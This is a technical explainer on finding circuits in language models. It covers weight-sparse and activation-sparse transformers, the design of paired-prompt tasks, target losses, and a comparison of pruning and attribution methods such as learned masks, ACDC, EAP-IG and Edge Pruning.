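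They see a good deal of room to speed up training. They decided against rebuilding their training code around sparse arithmetic because that would have slowed down their experiments, and the English-language replication reports training about three times as fast with its own code. But they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, even on specialised chips, because routing each weight separately takes up chip space that could be used for arithmetic. They also haven't been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One way to avoid training a sparse model from scratch is to start from an existing dense model, as *Sparse Weight Decomposition* does by rewriting a dense matrix as two sparse ones.

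### Sparse activations with dense weights

*Sparse Transformer* instead leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Its main model has five layers, with 256 residual channels and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. That is 32 neurons per channel, compared with four in GPT-2. At each token, each MLP layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so about 1 neuron in 1,000 is active at a time. Gao and colleagues usually allow 1 in 4. The training text is TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

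The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the loss approximately follows the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per residual channel and K is the number active at each token. Lowering K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. The main limit on width was dead neurons, which almost never activate. With 64 neurons per channel and 8 active, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

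To measure how readable the neurons are, the researchers sampled 100 from each model. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the texts that activated it most. Using only this description, it then tried to identify which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
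| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model's score above chance is about three and a half times that of the dense model with equal loss. Extra width explains only a small part of the difference, since a dense model of the same width scores 0.667. The researchers inspected some neurons by hand and found one that responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the output.

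This approach also takes much less compute. The sparse model has eight times as many MLP weights as the dense model with equal loss, and a GPU can process them in ordinary blocks. But the evidence comes from very small models trained on children's stories, and the researchers note that such models can't represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

The researchers also used the model to study how neurons become polysemantic, or come to have several meanings. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which has eight times as many. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This fits the superposition hypothesis, but the researchers imposed the compression, so the result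 doesn't show that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons in the same way.

For each of 16 prompts, the circuit search looked for a small set of neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction. It ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the expected token, then added them until the circuit gave that token at least 95% of its original probability with all other neurons set to zero. The median circuit had 12 neurons, the smallest 3 and the largest 49. For one prompt, the search failed to reach 95% within its limit of 50 neurons.

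In the main example, the prompt is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" and the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The circuit has 11 neurons. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a hungry character, and the rest raise the probability of "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, which is good evidence for that neuron's role. The circuit's small size is less surprising given that only eight neurons per layer are active at each token, so at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active on a ten-token prompt.

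A small circuit can also leave out other routes to the same answer. For a prompt about brushing hair and looking in the "mirror", three neurons reproduced the prediction, but removing them left the correct token with 90% of its original probability.

These circuits are much less detailed than Gao and colleagues' 12-node circuit for closing strings. Each covers a single prompt and contains only MLP neurons, while the attention heads still run in full. Every neuron has 512 incoming and outgoing weights, too many to draw, so the edges in the diagrams show measured causal influence.

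## Choosing the task and setting the target loss

A model with only 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 still has hundreds of thousands of edges, and they are not labelled by behaviour. So the researcher has to define the behaviour with a set of prompts and decide how well a circuit must do on them.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, based on simple Python code. Each task is a choice between two completions, and the earlier text determines which is right. The table gives shortened prompts for five tasks, with dots in place of unrelated lines of code.

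| Task | Prompt | Answer | Paired prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string | `print("hello` | `")` | `print('hello` | `')` |
| Close a list | `values = [[5, 3` | `]]` | `values = [5, 3` | `]` |
| Track a variable's type | `current = set()` … `current` | `.add` | `current = ""` … `current` | `+=` |
| Recognise a loop | `for x` | `in` | `while x` | `:` |
| End a line | `while True` | `:` | `return True` | a line break |

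Other tasks include copying a variable name after `self.x =`, choosing between `enumerate` and `range`, and guessing from a file's name whether the program will read or write the file. The variable-type task has two versions, one where the variable's name changes from pair to pair and one where it stays the same.

### Why the prompts come in pairs

In the string-closing task, the two prompts in a pair are identical except for the opening quote, so nothing else in the text can help a circuit get both right. Suppose a circuit ignores the opening quote and always gives the double quote probability p. Its average loss over the pair is

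−½ [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69 nats. Without this balance, a low loss could mean very little. If 97% of the strings had double quotes, a circuit could predict a double quote with 97% probability every time and average 0.13 nats without using the prompt at all.

The search can't delete the model's dense bigram table, but the table uses only the latest token, so ending both prompts with the same token also keeps it from solving the task. When the prompts match closely, though, methods that compare them can miss steps that work identically in both.

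### How tokenisation can spoil a task

The tokenizer may merge a quotation mark with the character after it, so a string could end with the token `"`, `")` or `",`. If only `"` counted as correct, a model that predicted `",` could be marked wrong despite choosing the right kind of quote. Gao and colleagues use `("` and `('` as the opening tokens and `")` and `')` as the closing ones, because each of these is always its own token.

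The list-closing task has a similar problem. After `[[5, 3`, a program could close both lists with `]]`, or close only the inner list and start another with `], [`. Both are valid Python, so a single bracket is not always wrong. But the tokenizer has one token for a bracket followed by a comma, so another inner list rarely follows the token `]` alone. Tokenisation also influenced the choice of sets and strings for the variable-type task.

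Sometimes the tokenizer rules out a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wanted addition problems in which every number was a single token. Only one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a tokenizer that encoded most two- and three-digit numbers this way, so they studied addition only in that model.

### What a loss of 0.15 nats requires

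For each task, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. If only the two completions compete, the loss on one prompt is

ln(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the logit of the right completion minus that of the wrong one. A loss of 0.15 needs d = 1.82, which makes the right completion about six times as likely as the wrong one.

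A circuit that meets the target average loss of 0.15 nats also chooses the wrong completion on at most 0.15/0.69, or about 22%, of the prompts, because each wrong choice between two completions has a loss of at least 0.69 nats. Its error rate could come close to 22% only if it were almost certain of the right answer on all the other prompts.

The target of 0.15 is a convention. Gao and colleagues also varied it from about half a nat down to a few thousandths, and stricter targets required more edges. A fixed target is also more demanding for some models than for others. A circuit at 0.15 is noticeably worse than a full model with a loss of 0.02 on the task, but if the full model's loss is 0.30, the circuit has to outperform the model it is supposed to explain. It therefore makes sense to measure the full model's loss on the task before searching.

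### Two completions or the whole vocabulary

The meaning of a 0.15-nat loss also depends on which tokens the softmax includes. Suppose the right completion has a logit of 3, the wrong one has 1, and the other 2,046 tokens in the vocabulary have 0. If the softmax includes only the two completions, the right one has a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13 nats, so the circuit meets the target. If it includes the whole vocabulary, the right completion has a probability of about 1% and the loss is 4.6 nats. To reach 0.15 nats over the whole vocabulary, the right completion's logit would have to be about 9.4 higher than all the others.

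A circuit scored on two completions only has to determine which kind of quote is right, while one scored on the whole vocabulary also has to determine that the string should end now, which may take more nodes. Circuit sizes from the two measures are therefore not comparable, even at the same target loss.

Gao and colleagues call the quantity "task cross entropy" but don't specify which tokens it covers. The two-completion version seems more likely because they describe the tasks as binary. The released code doesn't settle the question, since it appears not to include the pruning algorithm. OpenAI's page for one of the models, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, describes it as lightweight inference code, and *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* lists the pruning algorithm among the additions in its own code.

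That replication uses both measures. It computes the loss over the whole vocabulary for choosing between "he" and "she", but compares only the two candidates for choosing between "him" and "her" and between a full stop and a question mark. The punctuation task shows why restricting the comparison can be necessary. It includes only sentences where a dense model gives the right mark a probability above 30% over the whole vocabulary and above 80% when only the two marks are compared. For a sentence right at those thresholds, the dense model's loss is 1.2 nats over the whole vocabulary and 0.22 over the two marks. A whole-vocabulary target of 0.15 would require much higher probabilities than the dense model gives, because many sentences could reasonably continue with another word.

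### Two mechanisms that give the same answers

The task loss depends only on a circuit's outputs for the chosen prompts. Two mechanisms that give the same outputs on all these prompts have the same loss, and a search for the smallest circuit will favour the one that needs fewer nodes.

For example, suppose every prompt in the string-closing task contains exactly one string. One possible mechanism finds the latest opening quote and copies its type. Another checks whether a double quote occurs anywhere in the prompt. Both are always right on these prompts. They disagree on a program with two strings:

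```
log("start")
print('hello
```

Here the copying mechanism predicts a single quote and the other mechanism predicts a double quote. If a model contained both and normally relied on copying, the search could still return the other mechanism.

The two versions of the variable-type task show how prompts can exclude such shortcuts. If the variable is always called `current`, a channel that responds to that word may be enough to link the variable to its value. Varying the names means the circuit has to work for all of them. Even with varied prompts, though, a low loss doesn't prove that the model performs the task. In the replication, a search found a small circuit for a nonsense task.

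### Testing circuits on variants of a task

Rai and colleagues tested how much circuits depend on the choice of prompts. Their nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, and their models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each edge with a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the answer and kept the top 5% of edges. To measure how well a circuit C reproduces the full model G, they calculated

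(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every part taking its activation from a corrupted prompt. They call this score faithfulness. A score of 1 matches the full model, 0 is no better than the corrupted baseline, and negative scores are possible.

They first mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and a box task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama, they found a separate circuit for each task, and then one for an equal mixture of the two.

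| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks even though they don't share a single mechanism. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the box circuit, and 2% were in neither. A researcher who thought the mixture was one task would get a high score and could easily conclude that the circuit was one mechanism.

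To see whether this could happen within an ordinary task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of completing a sentence with the right name, 17 of the box task, 5 of addition and 3 of continuing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the difficulty, the wording or the kind of object. For example, one addition variant had three numbers instead of two, and one name variant used "Person X" instead of first names. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. Rai and colleagues then tested each circuit on related variants, making 136 pairwise comparisons across the three models.

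| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 comparisons, but 101 of those comparisons were on the box task. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the score dropped by more than sampling noise, so some failures may be small. Others are large. In Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

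One-way transfer can occur when the harder variant uses everything the easier one does and more, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two unrelated mechanisms. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are stronger evidence of different mechanisms. Their circuits also shared fewer edges, with a median overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

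Rai and colleagues also tried grouping prompts automatically by which edges scored highest on each, then finding one circuit per group. This completely separated mixtures of different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits from random groups. Researchers can therefore use the method to look for signs that a task needs splitting, but not yet to decide where to split it.

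### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani examined whether examples of the same task use the same nodes, and whether those nodes matter more to that task than to others. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

Consistency is the average share of an example's nodes that recur in at least half of the task's examples. Median consistency was 89% for heads and MLP layers but only 4% for single neurons. A second scoring method gave 78% and 4.5%.

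To measure specificity, they set a circuit's nodes to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples. For task A,

specificity gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 50 points and ablating the other five circuits lowered it by 20 points on average, the gap would be 30 points. The average gap was close to 30 points for neuron circuits and far smaller for circuits of heads and MLP layers.

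Overlap between the coarse circuits helps explain the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. The neuron circuit for completing names was an important exception, because ablating it did not change accuracy on that task. Features from sparse autoencoders did not resolve the trade-off in Gemma-2-2B, where feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

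### What to expect from finer nodes

A circuit risks combining two mechanisms whatever the size of its nodes. Each of Gao and colleagues' circuits covers all of a task's prompts, so if some prompts need one mechanism and others need another, a successful circuit may have to contain both. It may also leave one out, because an average loss can hide failures on a minority of prompts.

The exact transfer rates are unlikely to carry over. Circuits of single neurons and channels may well transfer less often than circuits of heads and layers, because keeping a whole head for one variant also keeps the channels that another variant needs, while a finer search can delete them. But a weight-sparse model may spread one mechanism over fewer nodes, which could make transfer easier.

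The 4% consistency figure applies even less directly. Li and Subramani chose neurons separately for each example in dense models, with roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons per example. Gao and colleagues' search requires one set of nodes to work for every prompt, so some consistency is built in. A more useful test for their method is to repeat the search with new prompts or a different random start and compare the circuits. The replication repeated it with a different random start, and its circuits sometimes behaved very differently on prompts where both names had the same gender. The specificity result is more encouraging for fine-grained circuits, but each new circuit still needs its own test.

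### A checklist for a new task

- **Held-out variants.** Before searching, set aside prompts that present the same problem in another form. For closing strings, these could include longer strings, strings containing an apostrophe, and programs with several strings. Run both the circuit and the full model on them. If both fail, the circuit may still be an accurate description; if only the circuit fails, it is missing something.
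- **A control task.** Ablate the string-closing circuit and measure the loss on closing lists, then do the same with a random set of nodes of equal number and type. If the circuit is specific, ablating it should harm string closing much more than list closing.
- **Inputs on which rival mechanisms disagree.** Write down at least two rules that would solve every prompt in the task, then construct prompts where they give different answers. Run the full model on these prompts first, to find out which rule its behaviour fits, and then check whether the circuit gives the same answers.

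## Searching for the smallest subgraph that does the task

After choosing a task and a target loss, the researcher looks for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the average loss at or below the target. Trying every subset is impossible because a model with 180,000 nodes has 2^180,000 of them. Gao and colleagues instead give every node a switch and use gradient descent to set all the switches together. The model's weights stay fixed, so the search can remove parts of the model but not retrain them.

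### The pruning algorithm

Every residual read, query, key, value, neuron and residual write has a switch where its activation appears. The switches form a mask that is the same for every prompt and token. Switching a node off fixes its activation at the average over the pretraining text.

Each switch has one adjustable parameter, t, between −1 and 1. The node is on if t is positive and off otherwise. The pseudocode below gives the starting values of the main settings in brackets.

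```
PRUNE(model, task, target loss = 0.15, settings)

  for each node i:
      mean[i] = average activation of node i on pretraining text
      t[i]    = random normal (mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.01)
      clamp t[i] to [-1, 1]

  repeat for a fixed number of steps:
      take 64 prompt pairs (128 sequences)
      for each node i:
          on[i] = 1 if t[i] > 0, otherwise 0
      run the model, replacing each activation x of node i by
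          on[i] * x + (1 - on[i]) * mean[i]
      objective = task loss + penalty * (number of nodes on)   [0.0001]
      compute gradients, using the slope of sigmoid(t / T)
          in place of the slope of the step function           [T = 1]
      clip the gradients and update t with AdamW               [rate 0.003]
      clamp every t[i] to [-1, 1]
      lower the learning rate

  rank the nodes by t
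  bisect to find the k at which the top k nodes just reach the target
  fit a scale and a shift to the final logits (16 steps of L-BFGS)
  return the k nodes

TUNE(model, task)

  repeat 32 times:
      ask CARBS for 8 combinations of settings
      run PRUNE with all 8 in parallel
      report the 8 results to CARBS
  return the smallest circuit that reaches the target
```

The step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an exact gradient would never move any parameter. Gao and colleagues therefore use the step when they run the model, but substitute the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when they compute gradients. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but usable. At a temperature T of 1, the substitute slope is 0.25 at t = 0 and still 0.20 at t = ±1, so a deleted node still receives nearly the full gradient and can return if later deletions make it useful.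 At a temperature of 0.1, the slope at ±1 would be more than 5,000 times smaller than at 0, and parameters there would hardly move.

The mask at the end of training rarely gives exactly the target loss, so the algorithm uses bisection to find how many nodes to keep. It tries a number, moves up if the loss is too high and down if the loss is below the target, and halves the range each time. Even for 180,000 nodes, this takes only about 18 trials. Gao and colleagues don't specify how they rank the nodes at this stage, but ordering them by t is the natural choice. They report that the final number of nodes sometimes differs greatly from the number that training left on.

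The last step corrects the circuit's confidence by scaling and shifting its logits. A circuit that always prefers the right completion by a logit margin of only 1 has a two-way loss of 0.31 nats, which misses the target. Doubling all its logits lowers the loss to 0.13 without changing any nodes. The shift has to differ between tokens, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Gao and colleagues fit both corrections with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser for small, smooth problems, and say they are unsure whether this is principled in general. Anyone reimplementing the method has to decide whether the target applies before or after the corrections. Fitting them inside each bisection trial makes the finished circuit meet the target.

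The tuning program, CARBS, proposes new values for eight settings based on earlier results, including the penalty, the learning rate, the temperature and the initial noise. It runs 32 rounds of 8 searches for each combination of model and task, which makes 256 searches per combination and 5,120 for all 20 tasks. Early rounds generally give poor circuits and later rounds give much better ones, so a large circuit from one run at the starting values is weak evidence about the model.

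### Which nodes survive the penalty

With a penalty of 0.0001 per node, a node is worth keeping if deleting it would raise the task loss by more than 0.0001 nats. The table applies this rule to four nodes, assuming that the rest of the circuit stays the same.

| Node | Change in task loss if deleted | Change in objective if deleted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.0200 | +0.0199 | keep |
| B | +0.0003 | +0.0002 | keep |
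| C | +0.00004 | −0.00006 | delete |
| D | −0.0010 | −0.0011 | delete |

Node C improves the predictions a little, but not enough to outweigh its penalty. Node D makes the predictions worse, so deleting it improves both parts of the objective.

However, the penalty mainly influences which nodes rank highest, and the target loss determines how many of them stay. If training ends at a loss of 0.11 and the target is 0.15, bisection can keep deleting nodes until the loss has risen by 0.04 nats. It may well remove B, and perhaps A too. If the penalty was so high that training ended at a loss of 0.30, bisection has to restore some nodes to reach the target.

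Nearly every node starts on, because the initial values average 0.1 and vary by only about 0.01. With 180,000 nodes on, the penalty is 18 nats, far more than a typical task loss. When a parameter's gradient is steady, AdamW moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the value for a node with no effect on the task falls from 0.1 to 0 in about 33 steps.

The search estimates all the effects in the table from one gradient calculation instead of deleting each node in turn. For each node, it multiplies the difference between the activation and its average by the rate at which the loss changes with that activation, then combines the results over the tokens and prompts in the batch. If the estimated reduction in loss from keeping the node exceeds the penalty, t rises; otherwise it falls. The search repeats the calculation at every step with the current mask, so a node's estimated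 value can change as others are removed.

### Redundant pairs

A node's value can depend on whether another node is present. The next table shows three kinds of pair in a circuit for closing strings. Each loss is an average over a double-quoted and a single-quoted prompt, calculated using only the two possible completions.

| Pair | Both on | Only one on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: either gives a margin of 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
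| Additive: each adds 1.5 to the margin | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Offsetting: one favours double quotes by 2, the other single quotes by 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Each node in the interchangeable pair appears to contribute nothing while the other is on, so the penalty lowers both parameters. If they cross zero at the same step, the loss jumps from 0.05 to 0.69 and the search has to turn at least one node back on. If the initial noise makes one cross first, the next gradient calculation gives the other its full value and the search keeps it. Which node it keeps is then a matter of chance. A method that scores every node once, with the whole model intact, would give both a score near zero and drop both.

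Deleting either node of the additive pair raises the loss by 0.15 nats, so the search keeps both. One node with its output doubled would have the same effect, but the search can't find this solution because it can only switch nodes on or off, not amplify them. Gao and colleagues found such a case in their circuit for closing lists, where two attention layers wrote closely matching values to the same residual channel. They removed the later write by hand and scaled up the earlier one. To check that the later write was redundant, they replaced it with a linear function of the earlier one. On ordinary text, this raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for setting the later write to zero. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

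In the offsetting pair, the two nodes cancel each other, and the rest of the circuit gives a margin of 3 without them. Deleting both would leave the margin unchanged, but deleting only one increases the error by 0.11 nats, about a thousand times the penalty. Any method that tests one deletion at a time will therefore keep both. Learned masks can remove them, but only if both mask parameters fall below zero at about the same time.

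A query and its matching key can cause the opposite problem, because an attention head multiplies them. If the search sets deleted nodes to zero and both are off, switching on either one alone changes nothing. Both therefore get zero gradient from the task, and the penalty keeps them off. With mean ablation, the key can still come back on if the average query isn't zero. A shared switch for each pair, which Gao and colleagues recommend in hindsight, would avoid the problem.

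### Earlier searches in dense models

Cao, Sanh and Rush had already used gradient descent in 2021 to learn fine-grained masks in dense language models, with a smooth approximation in place of the step function. Gao and colleagues regard the resulting circuits as too large to interpret directly. When they tried a similar smooth method for pruning their own models, it did no better than the step function.

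In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which removes edges one at a time. It uses the coarse graph of heads and MLP layers common in work on dense models. For each edge, ACDC replaces the earlier component's contribution with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures the effect on the output. If the effect is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search. Conmy and colleagues found this worked better than learning masks on nodes.

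The advantage of ACDC is that it bases every decision on a real intervention instead of an estimate. It also handles interchangeable parts sensibly, because after deleting one it keeps the other. But the order of testing decides which one it keeps, and pairs whose effects cancel stay in the circuit. Its greatest drawback is that it is slow. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that ACDC took more than five hours to search GPT-2 small with 200 examples, which is about 0.6 seconds for each of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges. At the same speed per edge, searching it would take almost four weeks, and the actual search would take longer because each run of the larger model is much slower.

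#### Ranking by gradients

Attribution patching avoids the separate tests by using a gradient to estimate the effect of every intervention at once. For a single activation a,

estimated change in loss = (a on the corrupted prompt − a on the original prompt) × slope of the loss at the original a

The method scores an edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output, channel by channel, by the gradient at the later component's input, then adding up the products. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied this method to edges in 2023 and called it edge attribution patching. The researcher ranks the edges by score and keeps the top ones, up to the chosen circuit size.

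The estimate is poor when the curve is flat at the original activation but steep elsewhere. Suppose the loss is ln(1 + e^(−a)), with a = 6 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true increase in loss is 0.69. At a = 6 the slope is only −0.0025, so the estimated increase is −6 × −0.0025 = 0.015, about 2% of the true value. Integrated gradients, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov added to the method in 2024, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and original values. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in this example rises to 0.68. The combined method, EAP-IG, is still widely used. But averaging doesn't fix the problem of interchangeable pairs, because the method scores each member while the other is still available.

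#### Learning masks on edges

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for every edge. The later component receives the earlier one's output on the original prompt if the value is 1, its output on the corrupted prompt if the value is 0, and a blend of the two for values in between. During the search, the method draws each mask value at random from a distribution that training adjusts. It stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then clips the values to between 0 and 1, so many are exactly 0 or 1. A second term in the objective pushes the share of deleted edges towards a target that rises during the search. At the end, a threshold turns every mask value into 0 or 1.

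The blending makes ordinary gradients available, but the blended network is not quite the one that remains after rounding. Gao and colleagues' switches, in contrast, are fully on or off in every run. Edge masks also need a lot of memory. Because each component can receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, the program has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum for the residual stream.

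The following comparison uses GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Each circuit keeps 3.4% of the edges. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, with 0 for a perfect match. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
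|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not feasible | not feasible |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Extra examples barely slow Edge Pruning because it takes a fixed number of training steps. At higher sparsity, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, such as a version of the same task with only one sentence template. The table also uses attribution patching without integrated gradients, so it understates how well gradient ranking could perform even in 2024.

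Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from short programs with Tracr. In CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates Boolean expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit contains less than 0.03% of the model's edges, but it is still large enough to be hard to interpret.

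### How the methods compare now

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a shared benchmark for circuit searches in *MIB*. Earlier studies had tested methods on different tasks and scored them in different ways. *MIB* covers four kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions, and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It evaluates each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that a lucky choice of threshold can't determine which method ranks best. Attribution methods and learned masks located circuits best.

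In weight-sparse models, the evidence favours learned masks more clearly. Gao and colleagues found that their learned masks gave much smaller circuits than selecting the top nodes by gradient attribution, at every target loss they tried. One likely reason is that the learned search recalculates each node's value as the circuit shrinks, while a ranking uses values from the full model. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since a ranking has few settings to tune. The result also doesn't show that learned masks would beat the best attribution methods of 2026.

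Recent attribution methods mostly improve the gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass to account for interactions between parts of the model. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and Arora and colleagues later adapted, can replace integrated gradients directly. Another new method, CEAP, is intended to identify important edges in a more principled way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable when the prompts changed.

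All these methods start afresh on each task. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and can remove up to 30 at a time. It chooses them one by one, rescoring the remaining edges after each choice so that it can avoid removing two that matter only as a pair. After training on 12 tasks, it found circuits for seven new ones without further training. Brief extra training on each new task made the circuits smaller, reducing the one for gendered pronouns from 628 edges to 390. The work shows that a learned search policy can transfer to new tasks, but a separate search for each task still gave smaller circuits with less computation.

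For a weight-sparse model, the learned-mask algorithm is the best-supported starting point. A gradient ranking is useful as a quick check because it takes seconds and needs no tuning. ACDC is useful on a small graph, or for testing the last few dozen parts of a circuit that another method has found.

### Pruning nodes or pruning edges

The main argument for pruning nodes in a dense model is that it has far fewer nodes than edges. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so edge searches usually treat whole heads and MLP layers as nodes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, show how much detail this can leave out. They compared their search, which learns masks for everything from blocks to neurons, with edge methods on the name task in GPT-2 small.

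| Method | Heads removed | MLP neurons removed | KL | Accuracy | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 19% | 0% | 2.45 | 0% | 21 seconds | 73 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0.17 | 95% | 46 minutes | 33 GB |
| Node masks | 76% | 74% | 0.47 | 96% | 6 minutes | 6 GB |

The node search removed about three quarters of the MLP neurons, and the remaining circuit answered correctly as often as Edge Pruning's. The edge methods removed no neurons because they don't test them individually, and the comparison counts a component as removed only if no edges connect it to the rest. The node circuit was smaller and took less compute to find, but Edge Pruning's circuit matched the full model's probabilities more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for the node circuit.

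Haider and colleagues acknowledge that node masks identify the surviving parts but not which of them exchange information. In a dense model, every surviving neuron has a weight to every surviving channel in its layer. Edge masks can identify which of these connections matter.

Weight sparsity weakens the case for pruning nodes rather than edges. A model with 180,000 nodes and 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 has about 400,000 edges, only a little over twice the number of nodes. Edge Pruning's memory problem shouldn't arise either, because each of these edges is a weight inside one layer. Switching off the weight w from a node with activation x would replace w·x with w times the average of x, a constant that the program can add to the bias. Gao and colleagues prune nodes in their own search but describe pruning edges directly as the ideal.

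The two approaches also work well together. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so the final version of Edge Pruning adds a mask for each node that can remove all its outgoing edges at once. Haider and colleagues pruned nodes first and then edges, and the second stage removed a further 3.7 percentage points of the edges on the name task. For a circuit in a weight-sparse model with a few dozen nodes left, this second stage can be as simple as testing each remaining weight by ablation, which takes a researcher minutes.

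### Signs that a search has failed

The clearest failure is a search whose circuit never reaches the target loss. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, only 77 of 100 searches on one model and task found a circuit with a loss below 0.15, even though CARBS had already tuned the settings. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no small circuit exists.

#### Leftover nodes

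A search can reach the target and still keep unnecessary nodes. Gao and colleagues' algorithm often leaves a few nodes with a negligible effect on the loss, which they removed by hand before interpreting the circuits. Some of these nodes are easy to find because they have no path to the output, so their activations can't affect the prediction. This happens when every edge out of a node leads to a deleted node. Tracing backwards from the logits and deleting every node the trace doesn't reach removes them. For queries and keys, the trace has to include their effect on the attention weights, since they have no outgoing edges of their own.

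Other leftovers show up only in tests. The simplest test is to delete each remaining node in turn, measure the loss, and permanently remove the node whose deletion raises it least, repeating until another removal would push the loss above the target. Testing pairs as well catches nodes that offset each other. A circuit of 30 nodes has only 435 pairs, so the extra runs take little compute. A large number of leftovers may also mean that the penalty was too low or the training too short.

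#### Miscalibrated outputs

A pruned circuit often chooses the right token with the wrong confidence. One cause is that deleting nodes tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation step multiplies the remaining signals by a larger factor than it does in the full model. Comparing the loss before and after fitting the scale and shift shows how much this correction matters. A drop from 0.17 to 0.15 means it matters little, but a drop from 0.60 to 0.15 means the circuit passes largely because of an adjustment that the original model doesn't contain.

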